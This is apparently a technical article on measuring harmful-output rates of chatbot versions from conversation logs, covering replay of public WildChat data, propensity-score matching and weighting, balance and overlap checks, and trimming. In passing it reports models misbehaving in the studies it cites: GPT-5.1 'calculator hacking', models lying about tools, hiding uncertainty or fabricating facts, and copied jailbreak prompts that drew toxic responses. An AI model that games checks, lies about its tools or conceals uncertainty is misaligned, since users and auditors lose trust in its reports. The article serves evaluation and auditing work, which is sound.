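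New features lead users to write prompts that old logs don't contain. If the new version can send email and the old one couldn't, replay gives almost no information about harmful emails. World events and seasons also change the prompts. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so their rates apply only to the remaining ChatGPT conversations.

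Replay also can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Sampling risky prefixes more heavily and reweighting the results would help with rare harms in familiar situations, but not with those that arise only from a new feature.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have a company's logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this approach with WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the resulting rates of harmful output with those in live traffic. The replayed rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic.

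For an auditor who wants to know which of two versions is safer, the more relevant result is that using WildChat correctly identified the version with the lower live rate 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance but still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The WildChat conversations reproduced one problem specific to a single model, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to its live rate, although they predate that model by more than a year.

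For the six categories most closely related to agents, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic, was a factor of only 3.6. Larger errors in the agentic categories are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

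Auditors also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model is being dishonest. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

An auditor with access to both versions can run them on the same WildChat prefixes and get a fair comparison for that prompt mix. This method needs no private data and works for any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

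The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to misbehave, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common, minor failures. Sheahan and Carroll couldn't tell which. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. Contamination is also possible because WildChat has been public since 2024.

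## Estimating propensity scores from logs when a version can no longer be run

Replay works only while the auditor can still run at least one of the versions. Otherwise, the auditor has only the conversations that each version had with its own users. One grader can still score both sets of stored responses. Accounting for differences in the prompts is harder because nobody controlled which prompts went to which version, so the auditor has to estimate from the logs how likely each prompt was to go to each version.

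### The balancing result

Write v for a prompt's recorded covariates and e(v), or e for short, for its propensity score.

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that among prompts with the same score, the covariates are independent of the version. Among prompts with a score of 0.8, for instance, the new version answered 80% of the Portuguese questions about chemicals and 80% of the English requests for insults. A prompt's topic therefore doesn't help predict which version answered it, so the two versions' prompts at that score have the same mix of topics.

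The propensity score is the coarsest summary of the covariates that balances them between versions, and any finer summary also balances them. An evaluator who wants a separate result for each language can therefore match on both the score and the language, and the other covariates should still balance.

To estimate the effect of the new version, Rosenbaum and Rubin require not only balance but also what they call strong ignorability. This means that prompts with the same v have no unmeasured differences and that 0 < e(v) < 1, a condition known as overlap.

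Under these conditions, the difference between the two versions' harmful-output rates at a given score is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on prompts with that score. Averaging those differences over the target mix gives the overall effect.

Propensity-score methods also assume that the result for one prompt doesn't depend on which version answered another. Chatbot users can break this assumption by resending a request after a refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how refusals affect chatbot users, matched similar prompts in a log of GPT-3.5 conversations, and 455 of the 739 pairs were nearly identical in wording. If a user takes a refused request from the old version to the new one, the second prompt exists only because of the first answer. Keeping only each user's first attempt at a request would reduce the problem.

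### From two logs to one comparison

1. Pool the two logs, keeping the first exchange of each conversation and a record of which version answered.
2. Set the harm labels aside.
3. Choose covariates that were fixed before the answer and that could predict harm.
4. Fit a model that predicts from these covariates which version answered. Its prediction for each prompt is the estimated propensity score.
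5. Use the scores to match, stratify or weight the prompts.
6. Check that the covariates balance, and refit the model if they don't. Then bring back the harm labels and compare the rates.

The labels are not used until the end, for the same reason that blocks should be formed before grading. Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023), in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, define design as the work done before looking at any outcomes.

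Matching takes prompts with similar propensity scores from the two logs and pairs them. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, matching mainly estimates the effect in the treated group, which here means the new version's prompt mix. Stratifying divides the prompts into blocks by score and then standardises the harmful-output rates across the blocks. Five blocks are used most often, according to *The performance of different propensity-score methods for estimating differences in proportions*. Weighting keeps every prompt but counts it more heavily if its version seldom received prompts of that kind.

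### Which covariates to include

Useful covariates include the prompt's topic, language and length, a classifier's risk score based only on the prompt, and the user's subscription tier. An embedding of the prompt can add much of what these miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

A risk score alone is too crude for matching. In Kireyev's data, OpenAI's moderation tool gave about the same low score to a request for code to destroy the world and to an exam question about a facial nerve. Matching only on that score gave results that typically differed from the study's main estimates by 4.4 percentage points. Also requiring similar embeddings reduced the difference to 1.2 points.

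A simple label for jailbreaks is also crude. In *WildChat*, the paper that introduced the public log, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) tracked seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet. The prompts drew toxic responses between 16% and 71% of the time, depending on the prompt. If the old version's users favoured one of these prompts and the new version's users another, the label would hide the difference.

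No feature of the response, such as its length, can serve as a covariate, because adjusting for it can hide a real difference between the versions. Suppose both versions receive the same 1,000 risky prompts. The old version refuses 800 in a sentence and answers 200 at length, 50 of them harmfully, so its harmful-output rate is 5%. The new version refuses 900 in a sentence and answers 100 at length, 25 of them harmfully, for a rate of 2.5%. For both versions, a quarter of the long responses are harmful and none of the short ones are. An analyst who included response length as a covariate would therefore find no difference, even though the new version halved the rate by refusing more often.

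Later user messages cause the same problem, since users write them in reply to the version's output. Reweighting can't easily fix this. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which studies switching models partway through a task, explains that the standard correction weights each logged step by how likely the other model was to have taken it. For free text, that probability is almost always close to zero.

Keeping only first exchanges would leave roughly 60% of the responses in WildChat unused, because its conversations average about 2.5 exchanges. The evaluator can include the later responses by defining the outcome as whether any response in the conversation was harmful, while still taking the covariates from the first message. The estimated difference between versions then includes their influence on how conversations develop, provided that one version answered throughout each conversation.

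Filtering a log can distort an estimate as much as a bad covariate can. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release of WildChat's largest edition leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. If a harmful response alone triggers the flag, the filter removes the cases an auditor needs to count. Kireyev used the restricted edition, which includes the flagged conversations.

### Weighting the worked table by hand

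The scores in the opening table are simple proportions, 0.4 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 for risky ones. Inverse weighting gives a prompt the weight 1/e if the new version answered it and 1/(1 − e) if the old version did.

| Version and kind of prompt | Prompts | Weight | Weighted prompts | Harmful | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, ordinary | 9,000 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 15,000 | 9 | 15 |
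| Old, risky | 1,000 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 5,000 | 50 | 250 |
| New, ordinary | 6,000 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 15,000 | 3 | 7.5 |
| New, risky | 4,000 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 5,000 | 160 | 200 |

The old version's weighted rate is 265/20,000, or 1.325%, and the new version's is 207.5/20,000, or 1.04%. The raw rate was higher for the new version, at 1.63% compared with 0.59% for the old. The weighted difference is 0.29 percentage points with a standard error of 0.19, so the data still don't rule out equal rates.

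Blocking with the pooled mix, in which 25% of prompts are risky, gives exactly the same figures. For the old version, the rate is 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 5% = 1.325%. The two methods must agree here because weighting gives each block its pooled proportion in both logs. If a block contains n prompts and one version answered m of them, each of those m prompts gets the weight n/m, so together they count as n.

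Different weights give the result for a different target mix.

| Target mix | Weight for old version's prompts | Weight for new version's prompts | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both logs pooled | 1/(1 − e) | 1/e | 1.325% | 1.04% |
| New version's log | e/(1 − e) | 1 | 2.06% | 1.63% |
| Old version's log | 1 | (1 − e)/e | 0.59% | 0.445% |

With a few discrete covariates, the analyst therefore has no reason to prefer propensity scores to blocks. The methods differ when the covariates are many or continuous, because almost every prompt is in its own block. Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that the simple proportion is then zero or one for most prompts, so the analyst needs a model to estimate the scores.

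The usual model is logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each covariate. Its score for a Portuguese jailbreak about chemicals draws on other Portuguese prompts, other jailbreaks and other questions about chemicals. This makes the comparison possible, but the result depends on the regression model. The regression gives a plausible score even to a kind of prompt that only one version ever received, a gap that is easy to notice in a blocked design because it leaves a block empty.

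### Why balance matters more than prediction

The propensity model is used to make the two sets of prompts alike, but a model that predicts the version well may do this badly. When a model has many covariates, analysts often shrink its predictions towards the average, which tends to improve its predictions on new data. Shrinking the scores in the worked table a third of the way towards the average of 0.5 would change them to 0.433 and 0.7. After weighting by these scores, 17% of the old version's prompts and 29% of the new version's would be risky. The harmful-output rates would be 0.95% for the old version and 1.20% for the new, so the new version would wrongly look worse again.

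Sant'Anna, Song and Xu (2020), in *Covariate Distribution Balance via Propensity Scores*, explain that the standard way to fit a logistic model, maximum likelihood, takes no account of balance. Researchers often fit the model, check the balance, add terms and repeat until the covariates balance. Sant'Anna and colleagues consider this ad hoc and warn that it can distort the final significance tests. Their alternative chooses the scores that make the weighted covariate distributions as similar as possible. It relies on a property of the true scores, which holds for any function f of the covariates:

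average of f, new version's prompts weighted by 1/e = average of f, old version's prompts weighted by 1/(1 − e) = average of f, all prompts

If f is 1 for risky prompts and 0 for ordinary ones, all three averages must be 25%. Scores of 0.4 and 0.8 pass this test, and the shrunken scores fail it.

A propensity model can also predict the version too well, so covariates that predict the version but not harm are better left out. Suppose the company released the new version in one region before another, and region is unrelated to harm. Adding region to the model might split the 5,000 risky prompts into two halves with scores of 0.98 and 0.62. Of the old version's 1,000 risky prompts, 50 would then come from the first region, each with a weight of 50, and 950 from the second, each with a weight of 2.6. This would cut their effective sample size from 1,000 to 190 without removing any bias.

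The same difficulty arises with Llama-2-13b-chat in Kireyev's study, where the scores predict whether a model refuses. The model refused 68% of risky prompts, and nearly half of the risky prompts had a score above 0.9. The interval for the estimated effect of a refusal was 23 points wide, even though the log contained 1,608 refusals. Dropping the prompts with extreme scores moved the estimate from −24.5 to −18.0 points.

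### How prompts reach one version or the other

Whether propensity scores can work at all depends on how the company assigned versions.

| What decides the version | Propensity score |
|---|---|
| Release date, with everyone switching at once | 0 before the date and 1 after it |
| Paid tier | 0 or 1 within each tier |
| The user, from a menu | Between 0 and 1, but unknown and partly due to unrecorded reasons |
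| A router with a fixed rule | 0 or 1 for each prompt |
| A router or gradual release with a random draw | Known, if the company logs the probabilities |

If everyone switches versions on the same day, the analyst can't include the date as a covariate, because no day has prompts for both versions. Leaving it out means assuming that time matters only by changing the recorded features of the prompts. Kireyev gives some support for this assumption. In a log of risky prompts to one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. The version hadn't changed, so the prompts probably had. But adding the date to the covariates changed the study's estimates by at most 0.13 points, which suggests that the embedding and risk score already captured the change. The study's outcome was whether users kept chatting, so the date might matter more for harm.

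Matching is harder when the subscription tier largely determines which model a user gets. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that Plus and Pro subscribers would get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default. Comparing logs from the two models would mostly mean comparing paying users with free ones. Including the tier as a covariate would leave little or no overlap in propensity scores, but omitting it would ignore a difference that could well affect the rate of harmful outputs.

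Letting users choose a version from a menu gives better overlap, but their reasons for choosing can bias the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a setting that let users return to legacy models. Someone who switches back to an old version may want it for a particular purpose, perhaps because it refuses less. Unless the covariates capture that purpose, the old version will look more harmful than it is.

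Routers are more promising, because the company knows the rule. But a router that always picks the model with the highest predicted score still gives every prompt a propensity of zero or one. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, propose running a small random share of prompts through several models, so that the company can tell a bad routing decision from a change in a model's quality. Routing rules also change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending some of its free users' questions to a reasoning model. An analyst with logs from before and after that change would need a separate propensity-score model for each period.

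Gradual releases could provide known propensity scores with little extra work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a gradual release of GPT-6.1 Terra in October, with availability depending on plan, region and workspace settings. If a company gave accounts access in random order and logged the share that had it each day, the analyst would know each account's chance of having the new version on a given day. When users must also select the version from a menu, as with Terra, the analyst should compare accounts with and without access, regardless of which version their users picked.

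Even when the true propensity score is known, weighting by an estimated score can work better. Suppose an even random split happens to send 1,040 of 2,000 risky prompts to the new version. Weighting by the true score of 0.5 leaves the new version with slightly too many risky prompts, while weighting by the observed share of 0.52 removes the excess.

A small randomised experiment may be more useful than a large, biased log. Jin and Syrgkanis tested methods for choosing the best model to summarise each article, using real summaries but simulated user choices. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A method that used 2,000 logged choices fell short by 0.0128, while one that used only randomised data fell short by 0.0170 with 20 observations and 0.0121 with 200. Measuring rare harms would require far more than 200 randomised prompts.

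### Propensity scores on real chatbot data

No published study appears to have used propensity scores to compare harmful-output rates between versions. Kireyev comes closest in method, measuring whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. The study covered 15 models, using data from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations with many chatbots. The 1,025 covariates for each prompt were an embedding of the first message and its moderation score. The main estimates combined propensity weights with a model of the outcome.

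Adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. Refusals were more common for risky prompts, and people who sent those prompts were less likely to continue whatever the model did. Adjustment changed the result much less for GPT-4's March 2023 version, whose users were still an estimated 17.4 points less likely to continue after a refusal.

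Clustering the prompts by user made the standard error 6.55 times as large in a GPT-3.5 log of about 30,000 risky prompts from about 10,000 users.

In the GPT-4 Turbo log Kireyev used, one request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis appeared ten times, and the model refused it nine times. Randomness in the model's sampling therefore partly determined who received a refusal. Unless the company assigns versions at random, chance doesn't determine which version answers a request in the same way, so hidden differences between users are a greater risk in a comparison of versions than in Kireyev's study.

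Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used propensity scores to compare people. To test whether chatbots amplify delusional language, they simulated conversations with users modelled on real Reddit accounts. Before the simulations, they used propensity scores to stratify 1,166 people who posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia, and a much larger comparison group. The covariates were the number of posts, 74 measures of word use and an embedding. Stratifying reduced the average covariate difference between the groups from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations. However, the covariates came from users' posting histories, which delusional experiences may already have shaped, so matching on them could remove part of the difference under study.

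Published comparisons of versions have used other methods. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used WildChat to test whether users of later GPT versions wrote about a narrower range of concepts. It adjusted for confounders but didn't measure harm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harm across eight model releases, but it gave every model the same adversarial prompts, so it didn't need propensity scores.

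Zhao and colleagues compared harm over time in WildChat without adjusting for the prompts. The share of chatbot responses classed as toxic fell sharply after June 2023, which they attributed mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. A drop in toxic requests can't fully explain the fall, because toxic responses were more common than toxic user messages in April and May but less common afterwards. However, WildChat's GPT-4 service also received no traffic from July to October because its funding had run short. According to Kireyev's figures, the early version of GPT-4 rarely refused risky prompts, so its absence may explain part of the fall. Comparing successive GPT-3.5 versions on prompts with similar embeddings and risk scores would remove GPT-4's contribution and help separate the effect of the update from changes in the prompts.

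## Checking balance and overlap between the two prompt sets

A propensity model produces a score for every prompt even when the model is badly wrong, so the analyst has to check both balance and overlap before bringing back the harm labels.

### Measures of balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap between the two sets' averages by a typical standard deviation:

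SMD = (new average − old average) / √[(new variance + old variance) / 2]

The division puts covariates such as prompt length and risk score on the same scale. For a yes-or-no covariate, the average is the share p of prompts with the property, and the variance is p(1 − p). In the opening table, 40% of the new version's prompts and 10% of the old version's were risky, so the SMD is 0.74. Weighting by the correct propensity scores reduces it to zero. Weighting by the shrunken scores in the earlier example left risky shares of 29% and 17%, which reduces the SMD only to about 0.3.

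Many researchers accept any SMD below 0.1, but Peter Austin's *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* notes that there is no consensus on this threshold. It can be much too loose for rare harms. Suppose that after matching, 10% of the old version's prompts and 13% of the new version's are risky. The SMD is 0.09, which passes, but at the rates in the opening table, the new version's advantage would shrink from 0.145 percentage points to 0.03. A doubling of the share of risky prompts from 1% to 2% also passes, with an SMD of 0.08.

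A better standard is the imbalance chance would produce. If a developer assigned n prompts to each version at random, the SMD of a continuous covariate would fall within ±1.96√(2/n) about 95% of the time. That is ±0.28 for 100 prompts per version and ±0.03 for 10,000. An SMD of 0.09 is unremarkable in a small matched set, but in a large one it suggests the propensity model needs revision. Austin also argues that the acceptable imbalance probably depends on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome, so the limit should be strictest for jailbreaks and risk scores.

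Two sets can have the same average and still differ. Suppose half of the old version's prompts have a risk score of 0.05 and half 0.15, while nine in ten of the new version's score 0.02 and the rest 0.82. Both averages are 0.10, so the SMD is zero, but only the new version received any dangerous prompts. The variance ratio, one set's variance divided by the other's, is 23 here, whereas it would be about 1 if the scores were similarly spread. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments in the insured?*, a study of health insurance in Ghana, used an acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.25, which it attributes to Donald Rubin.

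Combinations of covariates need checking too. If 10% of both sets are in Portuguese and 10% of both are jailbreaks, Portuguese jailbreaks could still make up 1% of one set and 5% of the other. Austin simulated a similar problem with two covariates whose combination affected who received a treatment. When the propensity model left out the combination, matching balanced each covariate well (SMD 0.04), but the combination had an SMD of 0.45 and the variance ratios were 0.65. The treatment had no effect, but the matched groups' mean outcomes differed by 0.35, compared with 0.02 when the model included the combination.

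The same checks can show how to repair the propensity model. In Austin's data on heart-attack patients, matching produced 2,430 pairs with no standardized mean difference above 0.03, but six of the eleven continuous covariates had variance ratios further from 1 than chance would explain. Allowing those six to have curved relationships with treatment in the model brought ten of the eleven ratios to between 0.93 and 1.03.

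Energy distance compares entire distributions and can use all the covariates at once, including an embedding:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new prompt) − (average distance between two old prompts) − (average distance between two new prompts)

If the two sets have the same distribution, a new prompt is on average as far from an old prompt as from another new one, and the result is zero. Otherwise, the result is positive. If the distance is 1 between a risky and an ordinary prompt and 0 between two of the same kind, the result for the opening table is 0.84 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. There is no general threshold because the result depends on how the analyst scales the covariates. The analyst can instead compare the result with its value before matching and with values from random splits of the pooled prompts.

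Another overall check is to train a classifier to predict which version received each matched prompt. Analysts usually measure its performance with the C-statistic, the chance that it ranks a random new-version prompt above a random old-version one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes a simulation in which the C-statistic after matching was strongly associated with bias in the final estimate. The analyst should test the classifier on users whose prompts it hasn't seen, because with a long embedding it could learn to recognise individual users.

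A classifier may tell the two prompt sets apart using a difference unrelated to harm, such as a temporary change in how people greet chatbots, so its success doesn't prove that the comparison is biased. It can also miss differences that matter. If risky prompts make up 1% of one set and 2% of the other, and the sets are otherwise alike, the best possible C-statistic is 0.505 and the energy distance is 0.0002. Because overall measures can miss a doubling of the most important prompts, the analyst should also check the main predictors of harm one by one.

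### Why significance tests are a poor check

Researchers often test whether each covariate differs significantly between the matched groups. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics in papers published* (Granger, Watkins and colleagues, 2020) covers 894 papers from leading medical journals. Of these, 36.6% used p-values to assess the propensity score, 34.6% used standardised differences, and 20.9% didn't report any assessment.

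But a p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the imbalance. For the sets with 10% and 13% risky prompts, the p-value is below one in a billion with 10,000 prompts per version. If matching discards all but 300 pairs and leaves the percentages unchanged, the p-value rises to 0.25. The difference is no longer significant, but the bias is as large as before.

In very large logs, significance tests can flag imbalances too small to matter. With a million prompts per version, shares of 10.0% and 10.1% differ significantly (p = 0.02), although this imbalance would change the old version's harmful-output rate by only 0.005 percentage points. Granger and colleagues add that such tests are about the populations behind the samples, whereas the bias comes from imbalance in the prompts being compared.

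### Checking properties that the matching left out

Matched prompts have similar propensity scores by construction, so similar score distributions don't show that the propensity model was correct. In Austin's simulation, the distributions looked nearly identical whether or not it was. Checking properties that the analyst didn't match on, such as the time of day or the label from a second topic classifier, is more informative. If these properties are also balanced, the covariates probably captured most of what differed between the logs.

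Matching prompts on some properties can worsen the balance on others. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) studied how the parts of GPT-2, a small language model, contribute to its answers about facts. They paired 500 prompts with others that were similar in how strongly the model favoured the right answer and in how much each layer contributed. They measured imbalance with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets have the same mix of categories and 1 when they have no categories in common. For the type of fact in the prompt, V was 0.229 in the matched pairs and 0.173 in random pairs. For the category of the answer, V was 0.091 in the matched pairs and 0.040 in random pairs.

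Guo and colleagues chose the matching to make their experiment on the model's internals realistic, not to balance the prompts, so this imbalance wasn't a failure of the study. Their main result also held after reweighting by type of fact. But an auditor who paired prompts by embedding alone could create the same kind of imbalance in a property that affects harm.

A low average imbalance across many covariates can hide large imbalances in a few. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used propensity weights to compare 347 respondents to a European Commission consultation on AI by how worried they were about safety. Weighting over 843 covariates reduced the average absolute SMD from 0.18 to 0.06, but 12 covariates still had an SMD above 0.2.

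If the covariates were all continuous, randomly splitting 347 people into halves would leave about 50 of the 843 above 0.2, so 12 is not many. But an imbalance in even one covariate matters if that covariate strongly predicts the outcome. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina report similar results after excluding the 12, but this is weak reassurance, because removing a covariate from the analysis doesn't make the groups more alike on it. In a comparison of prompts, if one of the 12 were a jailbreak label, the analyst would have to fix that imbalance whatever the average imbalance was.

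### Dates, features and languages that only one version saw

The target mix determines which gaps in overlap matter. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that some targets require overlap in only one direction. If the target is the new version's mix, propensity scores near 1 are a problem because those prompts have almost no counterparts in the old version's log, but scores near 0 are harmless because the target mix contains very few such prompts.

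Overlap fails most clearly when the version switches on a single date, because the analyst then can't adjust for calendar time. Comparing the week before the switch with the week after leaves less time for users to change, but it doesn't create overlap. If a news event in the second week leads many users to ask about explosives, the analyst can adjust for the topic but not for any unrecorded change in what those users want.

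During a staged rollout, the two versions overlap in time. Suppose a company gives the new version to a random 10% of accounts on day 1, 50% on day 5 and everyone on day 10. Both versions answer prompts for the first nine days, so the analyst can include the date as a covariate and compare versions within each day. The result describes only those nine days. If paying users get access first, the analyst also has to compare versions within subscription tiers, and free users may have no overlap until the rollout reaches them.

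Serving both versions for months allows a longer comparison, but users' reasons for choosing a version can still bias the comparison. A company could instead keep a random 1% of accounts on the old version after the release. The date would then no longer determine the version, but each prompt in that group would have to represent about a hundred prompts.

New features and languages create gaps in overlap that no rollout can fill. If only the new version accepts images, every prompt with an image has a propensity score of 1, and it isn't clear what the old version's response to such a prompt would mean. If the company launched the new version in Swahili and never offered the old one in that language, the old version could in principle have answered Swahili prompts, but the log contains none of its answers. In both cases the analyst should exclude those prompts from the comparison and report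 the new version's harmful-output rate on them separately.

General rules for overlap can miss a gap in the risky prompts. *Risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection following use of fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotic safety, set its passing thresholds in advance. One required more than 20% of patients in both groups to have preference scores (propensity scores adjusted for the sizes of the groups) between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting the rule in advance is good practice, but the data in the opening table would pass easily because ordinary prompts, which make up most of both logs, score 0.4. The risky prompts score 0.8, so they all lie outside the range.

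### Why more covariates make overlap less likely

Adding covariates helps rule out unmeasured differences, but it also makes the model version easier to predict. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between the two assumptions the method depends on.

Small differences in many features can together identify a prompt's version with near certainty. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature occurs in 52% of one version's prompts and 48% of the other's. Every feature has an SMD of 0.08, which passes the usual test. Yet a classifier using all 1,000 features would identify the version correctly about 90% of the time, and only about a third of prompts would have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

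D'Amour and colleagues proved a general limit. Suppose every score lies between η and 1 − η, a condition they call strict overlap. If the two logs are the same size and the p covariates are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 within each log, then

average absolute difference in means ≤ √{ [1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / p }

The numerator depends only on how much overlap the analyst wants, so the permitted difference shrinks as covariates multiply.

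| Number of covariates | Largest average difference, scores 0.1 to 0.9 | Largest average difference, scores 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

With 1,000 covariates, all the scores can lie between 0.1 and 0.9 only if the raw logs differ by less than 0.1 on average before matching. Meeting this limit does not guarantee that all the scores fall in that range. The example with 52% and 48% is just within the limit, but two thirds of its prompts have scores outside that range.

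An embedding with a thousand numbers is less of a problem than the last row suggests, because its numbers are correlated. If a few underlying topics account for most of the variation, the limit is much looser. Overlap can also survive if the version depends on only a few covariates, such as region and subscription tier, however many others the analyst records. But an embedding captures topic, language and style together, so it can reveal many small changes in how people write. An auditor should be suspicious if a model with a thousand covariates, like the 1,025 in Kireyev's study of refusals, appears to show excellent overlap between logs from different months, because the model may be too simple to detect the differences.

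The analyst can test overlap by training a classifier on the raw logs to predict which version received each prompt. D'Amour and colleagues show that if every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η (strict overlap), no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. They also show that the share of prompts with scores in that range can't exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If a classifier identifies the version for 97% of prompts, at most 0.03/0.1, or 30%, can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

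### Effective sample size

Poor overlap produces a few prompts with enormous weights. Suppose a version's log contains 990 prompts with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 100. Kish's formula gives

effective sample size = (990 × 1 + 10 × 100)² / (990 × 1² + 10 × 100²) = 3,960,100 / 100,990 ≈ 39

The thousand prompts therefore give an estimate about as precise as 39 equally weighted ones would. Ten prompts carry half the total weight, so one harmful response among them would raise the estimated rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for one among the other 990.

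The analyst should calculate effective sample size separately for each version and choose a minimum in advance. Guo and colleagues set a minimum of 150 for their 500 pairs and obtained 350, which rose to 376 when they limited the most extreme weights.

Kish's formula can overstate the effective sample size in logs, where the old version's risky prompts may be scarce and therefore have large weights. When the old version's 10,000 prompts in the opening table are weighted to the pooled mix, the formula gives an effective sample size of 8,000. The actual standard error corresponds to about 4,300, because the heaviest weights fall on the prompts whose outcomes vary most. The formula understated the effective sample size for the test that sampled risky prompts heavily, because that design gave them small weights.

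### What trimming, overlap weights and coarser covariates change

The standard remedies for poor overlap make the estimate more stable, but they can change which prompts it describes. Suppose a router in the opening example sends 96% of risky prompts to the new version. The old version answers 9,000 ordinary prompts and 200 risky ones, and the new version answers 6,000 ordinary prompts and 4,800 risky ones. The harmful-output rates are the same as before, so the new version's rate is 0.05 points lower on ordinary prompts and 1 point lower on risky ones. The propensity score is 0.4 for ordinary prompts and 0.96 for risky ones.

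| Method | Share of risky prompts in the comparison | New rate minus old rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weights, pooled mix | 25% | −0.29 points | 0.39 |
| Trimming to scores of 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% | −0.05 points | 0.04 |
| Overlap weights | 5% | −0.10 points | 0.09 |
| Leaving out the risk covariate | 2% old, 44% new | +1.60 points | 0.14 |

Trimming discards prompts with extreme propensity scores. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which units to drop to estimate an average effect most precisely. If outcome variance is the same for all units, a unit with score e adds variance in proportion to 1/[e(1 − e)], which is about 25 times as large at a score of 0.01 as at 0.5. Dropping units with extreme scores can reduce the error even though the sample shrinks. Crump and colleagues found that keeping only units with scores between 0.1 and 0.9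 is close to optimal for a wide range of distributions, and *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009) repeats that advice.

Trimming changes the question being answered, as the title *Moving the Goalposts* suggests. Crump and colleagues say they have no special interest in the group that remains, and chose it because the data can support an estimate for it. In a well-known dataset on job training, their method drops 2,363 of 2,675 people because most of the comparison group were very unlike the trainees.

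For harmful output, the discarded prompts may be the ones that matter most. In the router example, trimming removes a quarter of the prompts but 202 of the 214 harmful responses. The remaining data give a fairly precise comparison on ordinary prompts, but a safety team would learn almost nothing from it about the risky ones. At the old version's rates, harm labels also vary nearly 50 times as much on risky prompts as on ordinary ones, so a trimming rule that accounted for this would favor dropping the risky prompts even more strongly.

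The cutoff can also affect the estimate. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's estimate was 1.01 with all 347 respondents. It fell to 0.58 when they kept the 243 with scores between 0.05 and 0.95, then rose to 0.84 under a stricter rule that kept 235. All three estimates were positive, but dropping eight more people changed the result so much that it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Overlap weights avoid a cutoff by weighting each prompt by its probability of being in the opposite group. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) introduced them under that name. A new-version prompt gets 1 − e and an old-version prompt gets e, so no weight can exceed 1. In the router example, the 200 risky prompts from the old version each get a weight of 0.96 and the 4,800 from the new version each get 0.04. The weighted totals are 192 risky prompts and 3,600 ordinary prompts on each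 side. With a few blocks, these weights are the same as those in the Mantel-Haenszel estimate of the difference in rates.

Lu, Li and colleagues explain in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (2026) that overlap weights exactly balance the mean of every covariate in the propensity model when the scores are estimated with logistic regression. A standardised difference of zero is therefore a result of the method and not evidence that the model is right, so the analyst still has to check the covariates' variances, combinations of covariates, and prompt properties left out of the model.

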